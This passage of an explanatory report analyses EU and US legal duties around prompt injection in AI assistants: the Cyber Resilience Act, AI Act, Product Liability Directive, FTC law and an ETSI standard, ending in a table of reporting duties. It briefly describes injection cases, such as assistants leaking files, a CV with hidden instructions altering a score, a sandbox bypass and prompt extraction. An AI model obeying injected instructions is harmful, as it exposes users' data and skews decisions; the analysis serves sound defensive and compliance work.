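The firm can learn from the adequate notice that a single attempt to steal a file succeeds 2% of the time when outside sending is on. Without containment, the assistant is worth having only if that rate is below 1.1%, so the firm should leave outside sending off until it has added containment. The vague notice could be entirely true of the same product and still give the administrator no reason to change that setting.

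## What the law requires

The law requires some of the notices and reports that a developer might publish voluntarily, or will by the end of 2027. In the European Union, the Cyber Resilience Act governs the security of products, the AI Act mainly governs high-risk uses of AI, and the new Product Liability Directive lets injured people claim compensation. The United States relies on older, more general rules against deceptive claims and dangerous products. None of the three EU laws uses the term "prompt injection", and most of the relevant duties have not yet taken effect, so courts have had little chance to decide how they apply to a flaw that cannot be patched.

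### Which AI products the Cyber Resilience Act covers

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) applies to hardware and software that companies supply commercially in the EU and that connect to a device or network. Its duties fall mainly on the manufacturer, the company that markets the product under its own name. For the email assistant, that is the developer, even if another company made the model. The product includes any remote processing it needs for one of its functions, if the manufacturer designed the remote software or is responsible for it.

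Whether the act applies depends largely on how customers get the software. On 27 July 2026 the European Commission published final, non-binding guidance on the act. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), software that users only access remotely usually falls outside the act, because the act applies only if the supplier provides something that users can operate on their side. A coding agent that programmers install, such as Claude Code, therefore probably falls under the act, along with the Anthropic model it calls. An email assistant that runs only in a web browser probably does not. If its developer also sells a phone or desktop app, the act would apply to the app and to the developer's servers behind it.

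The requirements are less clear when the model comes from another company. SCHUTZWERK's *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026) interprets the guidance as treating another company's generic storage service as a dependency, not as part of the product. A hosted model seems similar, but the developer would still have to check that it does not compromise the product. If the model counts as a component, the developer would also have to report any vulnerability it finds there to the model's maker. Piao and colleagues recommended such reporting as good practice.

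Hosted services that the act doesn't cover still have security duties. The act's recitals refer to a separate EU law, the NIS 2 Directive, which covers medium-sized and larger cloud providers and has its own incident-reporting requirements.

Free and open-source software is mostly exempt unless somebody makes money from it. An open-weight model does not automatically qualify, because the definition does not mention model weights and requires openly shared source code and a licence to use, modify and redistribute it freely.

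The reporting duties started on 11 September 2026 and apply to products already on sale. The other duties described here start on 11 December 2027. They apply to products sold before that date only if the products are later substantially modified, meaning changed in a way that affects compliance with the security requirements or alters the intended purpose. SCHUTZWERK warns that even a small feature can count as a substantial modification if it adds an interface or exposes new data. Giving a read-only email assistant the power to send mail would probably count.

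### Is prompt injection a "known exploitable vulnerability"?

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, any product that manufacturers place on the market from December 2027 must be "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw of a product that a cyber threat can exploit. A vulnerability is exploitable if an adversary could use it effectively "under practical operational conditions".

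Prompt injection seems to fit these definitions. The model's tendency to follow instructions in incoming text is a weakness, and attackers have used it outside the laboratory. This weakness is also well known. Under the March 2026 draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), a vulnerability is known if it appears in a public database such as the CVE list. A manufacturer may also know of one from a researcher's private report, its own tests or prominent coverage in reliable media. Read literally, the rule could therefore ban every agent that reads outside mail.

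There are good arguments against that reading. The ban applies "where applicable" and on the basis of the manufacturer's risk assessment. It concerns the vulnerabilities of a particular product, and the Commission's draft notes that a report of an exploitable flaw does not prove a given product is affected. Other parts of the act also imply that some attacks will succeed. For example, products must be designed to reduce the impact of incidents, and manufacturers must tell users about circumstances that could create significant risks. The draft calls the ban a "risk-based obligation" and tells manufacturers to weigh the severity, exploitability and likely impact of a newly discovered flaw. The law firm Freshfields reads the final guidance as not requiring manufacturers to fix every known vulnerability as soon as they discover it.

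But a developer must still act when a flaw cannot be fixed. Orrick reports that if the available measures cannot adequately address a risk, the manufacturer may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose. SCHUTZWERK adds that cost, commercial strategy and the company's own tolerance for risk are not enough to justify the remaining risk, and that a vague disclaimer does not make the customer responsible for an unresolved design problem. Although the invented firm can use its break-even rate to decide whether to buy the assistant, the developer cannot rely on a similar calculation about its own profits to show that the assistant is lawful.

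The law is most sensibly read as treating a specific prompt-injection flaw differently from the model's general susceptibility to prompt injection. If a report shows that the mail tool will send a contract to any address, the product has a known exploitable vulnerability, which the developer can remove by restricting the tool. The model's remaining tendency to follow instructions in incoming mail is then a residual risk, which the developer has to assess, reduce and document.

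This reading leaves some hard cases, because restricting tools cannot prevent a misleading summary. A regulator might accept that risk in a feature that summarizes newsletters but not in one that pays invoices based on a summary. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively. When the guidance came out, the EU had not yet cited any standard that would let a manufacturer presume its product complied, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026).

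### Handling the flaw and informing users

Manufacturers must handle vulnerabilities for as long as customers can expect to use the product, which normally means at least five years. They must address and remediate vulnerabilities without delay in relation to the risks they pose, test the product regularly, provide a contact address for reports, and enforce a policy on coordinated disclosure. The 96 AI vendors for which Piao and colleagues found no reporting channel will need one if they sell products that the Cyber Resilience Act covers.

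The act also requires a secure default configuration. For the email assistant, this supports keeping sending to outside recipients off until an administrator turns it on. A business customer can agree to a different configuration only for a product tailored to that customer.

Once a security update is available, the manufacturer must publish a description of the flaw, the affected product, the severity and what users should do. In justified cases, it may delay publication until users have had a chance to install the update. Anthropic fixed the Claude Code sandbox bypass without a CVE or a release note. That would be hard to reconcile with this duty once it applies, although the act does not specifically require a CVE.

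This duty covers only *fixed* vulnerabilities, so it does not oblige a developer to publish a flaw that nobody can fix. A separate rule requires a product's instructions to describe any known or foreseeable circumstance of its use that "may lead to significant cybersecurity risks". Letting an assistant read mail from strangers, search private files and write to outsiders in one session appears to be such a circumstance. If so, the developer will have to warn customers about this combination from December 2027, even though it has no update to offer.

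National authorities can fine a company up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching the main security, handling and reporting duties.

### Reporting attacks within 24 hours

Two kinds of event must already be reported. One is an actively exploited vulnerability, meaning there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw in a system without its owner's permission. The other is a severe incident, such as one that damages the product's ability to protect sensitive data or that can put malicious code into the product or a user's systems.

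For both exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents, the manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It files both through a single online platform, which passes them to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The final report on a severe incident is due within a month of the 72-hour notification, and the final report on an exploited vulnerability is due 14 days after "a corrective or mitigating measure" becomes available.

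That wording can apply to a flaw that has no patch. If the email assistant's developer releases a setting that blocks emails to outside addresses, the setting counts as a mitigating measure and its release starts the 14-day period. If no available measure reduces the harm, the final report has no fixed deadline, but the CSIRT can ask for interim reports.

The 24 hours start when the manufacturer becomes aware of the problem. According to SCHUTZWERK, this happens once an initial assessment shows, with reasonable certainty, that someone has exploited the flaw in the manufacturer's product or that an incident has compromised the product's security. A suspicious email or a published demonstration is not enough by itself, so Guan's attacks on test projects alone would not have triggered a report. A stranger stealing files through the assistant probably would. The reporting platform does not yet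 record when the manufacturer became aware of an exploited vulnerability, according to cyberresilienceact.eu, so the developer needs to keep its own record of that time.

It is unclear how often a developer must report the same class of flaw. If prompt injection in the assistant counts as one vulnerability, a single report might cover years of attacks. If each route of attack counts as a separate vulnerability, theft by email and theft by web page require two reports. The second reading is more useful to the authorities because each report would identify a route that users can block. On either reading, a successful attack may also be reportable as a severe incident.

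The manufacturer must also inform affected users, and all users where appropriate, about the vulnerability or incident and any steps they can take. The Cyber Resilience Act does not set a deadline in hours for this, but a CSIRT may inform users itself if the manufacturer is too slow. The duty does not require the manufacturer to give users working attack text.

The act does not require finders to report, but they may report any vulnerability to a CSIRT or ENISA. This gives them another route when a vendor does not reply. If a finder reports active exploitation, the CSIRT must tell the manufacturer without undue delay.

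### The AI Act and high-risk systems

The EU AI Act's main security duties apply only to high-risk systems. An ordinary email assistant is unlikely to be one. The recruiter's tool in David C's example probably is, because the act lists evaluating job candidates as a high-risk use.

Under Article 15 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must resist attempts by outsiders to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. These include inputs designed to make a model err, which can reasonably be read to include a CV with hidden instructions. The measures must be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, so a developer does not have to guarantee that every injection will fail. If the system also falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, meeting that act's essential requirements and declaring the required level of protection satisfies the cybersecurity part of Article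 15, but the separate rules on accuracy and robustness still apply.

Article 13 of the AI Act requires the developer (the "provider") to give deployers instructions that state what level of cybersecurity it has tested and which known or foreseeable circumstances could affect it. For the recruiter's tool, the instructions should mention the risk that a candidate's text can change the score. The act does not prescribe a particular metric, such as an attack success rate.

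Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs they control for at least six months. A deployer that has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay, and stop using the system. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

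The provider then has to report the incident to the authorities within 15 days under Article 73. The limit is ten days after a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious incidents also include serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU duties that protect fundamental rights. The theft of every applicant's file might qualify, though one undeserved interview probably would not.

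These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them. Cooley, a law firm, reports that the amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July. The rules will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to those embedded in products from 2 August 2028, according to the industry association Leaseurope.

Makers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since 2 August 2025. They must give documentation of their models' capabilities and limitations to companies that build on those models. The email assistant's developer can therefore ask for this documentation even though its own product is not high-risk. Makers of the most powerful models, which the act classes as posing systemic risk, must also carry out adversarial testing and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

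### When a weakness makes a product defective

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, lets people claim compensation from a manufacturer without proving it was careless. It covers software however customers receive it, including as a cloud service, so it can apply to an assistant that the Cyber Resilience Act does not cover.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court considers the product's design, instructions and foreseeable uses. It should also take safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements into account, according to the recitals quoted by gdpr.blog.hu (2024). A product can therefore be defective even if it works well until somebody attacks it. The attacker's part in the harm does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim.

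Genorma's *Reinforced role of European standards* explains that a product is presumed defective if it breaches a mandatory safety rule that protects against the kind of damage the injured person suffered. If a court decided that an assistant had reached the market with a known exploitable vulnerability, an injured user might not have to prove the defect separately. The manufacturer could still try to rebut the presumption.

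A missing warning can make a product defective because the court examines the instructions as part of the product. But according to the directive's recitals, a manufacturer cannot escape liability for a defect simply by listing every conceivable side effect. A warning in the manual therefore does little to protect a developer that leaves a dangerous combination on by default.

The lack of a known fix doesn't help the developer much either. The directive provides a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. Prompt injection has been publicly known since 2022, so a developer would struggle to argue that it was undiscoverable. The developer could argue instead that people cannot reasonably expect an assistant to resist every injection. That argument is stronger if the developer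 limited the harm and weaker if it advertised the product as secure.

The directive is of little use to the invented firm itself, because only individuals can claim. They can claim for death, injury, damage to property that is not used exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that they do not use professionally. Someone whose personal AI assistant followed an injected instruction and deleted their family photographs could have a claim. A customer whose file was only leaked would usually have to rely on data-protection law, because a breach of privacy alone does not create liability under the directive.

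Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Products that reached the market before that date remain under the old rules. If a country misses the deadline, a claimant generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company.

### Deceptive claims and missing warnings in the United States

Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. A security claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their decisions. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) does not have to show that the company meant to deceive anyone. Leaving out a crucial fact can also be deceptive.

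In 2020 the FTC accused Zoom of advertising end-to-end encryption while keeping keys that could give it access to customers' meetings. In 2024 it accused Evolv, which makes AI-based weapons scanners, of exaggerating what the scanners could detect. Both companies settled. Neither case concerned prompt injection, but the same reasoning would apply to a developer that advertised an assistant as "immune" to injection while its own tests showed successful attacks. The case would be less certain if a page praised the assistant's protections but omitted its known weakness.

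A practice can be unfair even if the company makes no false claim. The FTC must show that the practice causes substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh it. A clear warning next to a setting makes harm easier to avoid, but one that few customers will find may not.

State courts decide most failure-to-warn claims. In general, a product is defective if reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk of harm. A business suing over stolen files may have trouble using this rule, because courts disagree about whether software is a product and many refuse to award damages for purely financial loss in product liability cases. The business would often have to rely on its contract, which may limit what the developer owes.

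Courts may be becoming more willing to treat software as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims proceed against Character.AI over the death of a teenager, treating the chatbot app as a product for claims about its design. The parties later agreed to settle. Because the case involved a death, it is of little help to a firm that has lost only money.

In a US lawsuit filed in February 2025, the medical-AI company OpenEvidence alleged that a competitor, Pathway Medical, had used prompt injection to extract the hidden instructions of OpenEvidence's system. Because the defendant is the alleged attacker, the case cannot settle what a developer owes customers when an outsider hijacks their assistant. Anyone who needs an answer under US law should have a lawyer search current court and agency records.

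If an injection exposes personal data, the victims may have a right to be told. Every US state requires businesses to notify residents when certain kinds of personal information leak. Deadlines vary by state. New York's, for example, is 30 days from discovery.

### The ETSI standard

The European standards body ETSI has a baseline for AI security that covers this subject more directly. ETSI (2025) announced the first version, TS 104 223, in April 2025. It contains 13 principles and 72 more detailed provisions for the whole life of an AI system. ETSI issued its successor, EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, in December 2025. According to Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI*, the new standard includes indirect prompt injection among the risks specific to AI.

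The first version was based on a voluntary code of practice that the UK government published in January 2025. Under that code, a developer that identifies a threat it cannot resolve must tell the organisations operating the system, which must then tell their users. Developers should also have plans for reducing risks when they cannot provide an update. These provisions address unpatchable flaws more directly than the Cyber Resilience Act's rules on publishing fixes do.

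The standard does not bind anyone by itself. The Estonian standards body's page for it, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no related directive or regulation, so following the standard does not create a legal presumption of compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act. A deployer can make it binding on a supplier by writing it into the contract, and a court might treat it as evidence of reasonable care.

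### Who must tell whom

The first four columns list the settled duties, and the last lists the points that still depend on interpretation. The data-protection row comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). In 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR's 72-hour deadline to 96 hours.

| Who tells whom | What | Deadline | Applies from | Open to interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
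| Manufacturer to CSIRT and ENISA | Actively exploited vulnerability | 24 hours; 72 hours; final report 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure is available | 11 September 2026 | Whether each injection route is a separate vulnerability |
| Manufacturer to CSIRT and ENISA | Severe incident affecting the product's security | 24 hours; 72 hours; final report one month after the 72-hour notification | 11 September 2026 | Whether one hijacked session compromises the product's security |
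| Manufacturer to affected users | The exploited vulnerability or severe incident, and what users can do | After becoming aware; no fixed number of hours | 11 September 2026 | How quickly is quick enough |
| Manufacturer to users | Known or foreseeable circumstances that may create significant risks | With the product | 11 December 2027 | Whether a standing exposure to injection is such a circumstance |
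| Manufacturer to the public | Details of fixed vulnerabilities | Once an update is available, with delay allowed in justified cases | 11 December 2027 | Whether a partial fix counts |
| Manufacturer to a component's maker | A vulnerability in the component | On identifying it | 11 December 2027 | Whether another company's hosted model is a component |
| Medium-sized or larger cloud provider to its national authority or CSIRT | Significant incident under NIS 2 | 24 hours; 72 hours; final report one month after the 72-hour notification | Now, through national law | When an injection is significant |
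| Provider of a high-risk AI system to deployers | Tested level of cybersecurity, and what may affect it | With the system | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 if embedded in a product | How much detail about injection is enough |
| Deployer of a high-risk AI system to the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities | Serious incident | Immediately | Same dates | When an injection causes a serious incident |
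| Provider of a high-risk AI system to the authorities | Serious incident | 15 days at most, and less in the gravest cases | Same dates | When an injection causes a serious incident |
| Organisation responsible for personal data to the EU data-protection authority | Breach that may put people at risk | 72 hours | Now | Whether a contained attack put anyone at risk |
| Business to affected US residents | Leak of legally protected personal information | Varies by state | Now | Whether data that the assistant read, but did not send, has leaked |
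| Developer to US customers | No false or misleading security claims | Whenever it makes a claim | Now | Whether silence about prompt injection is deceptive |
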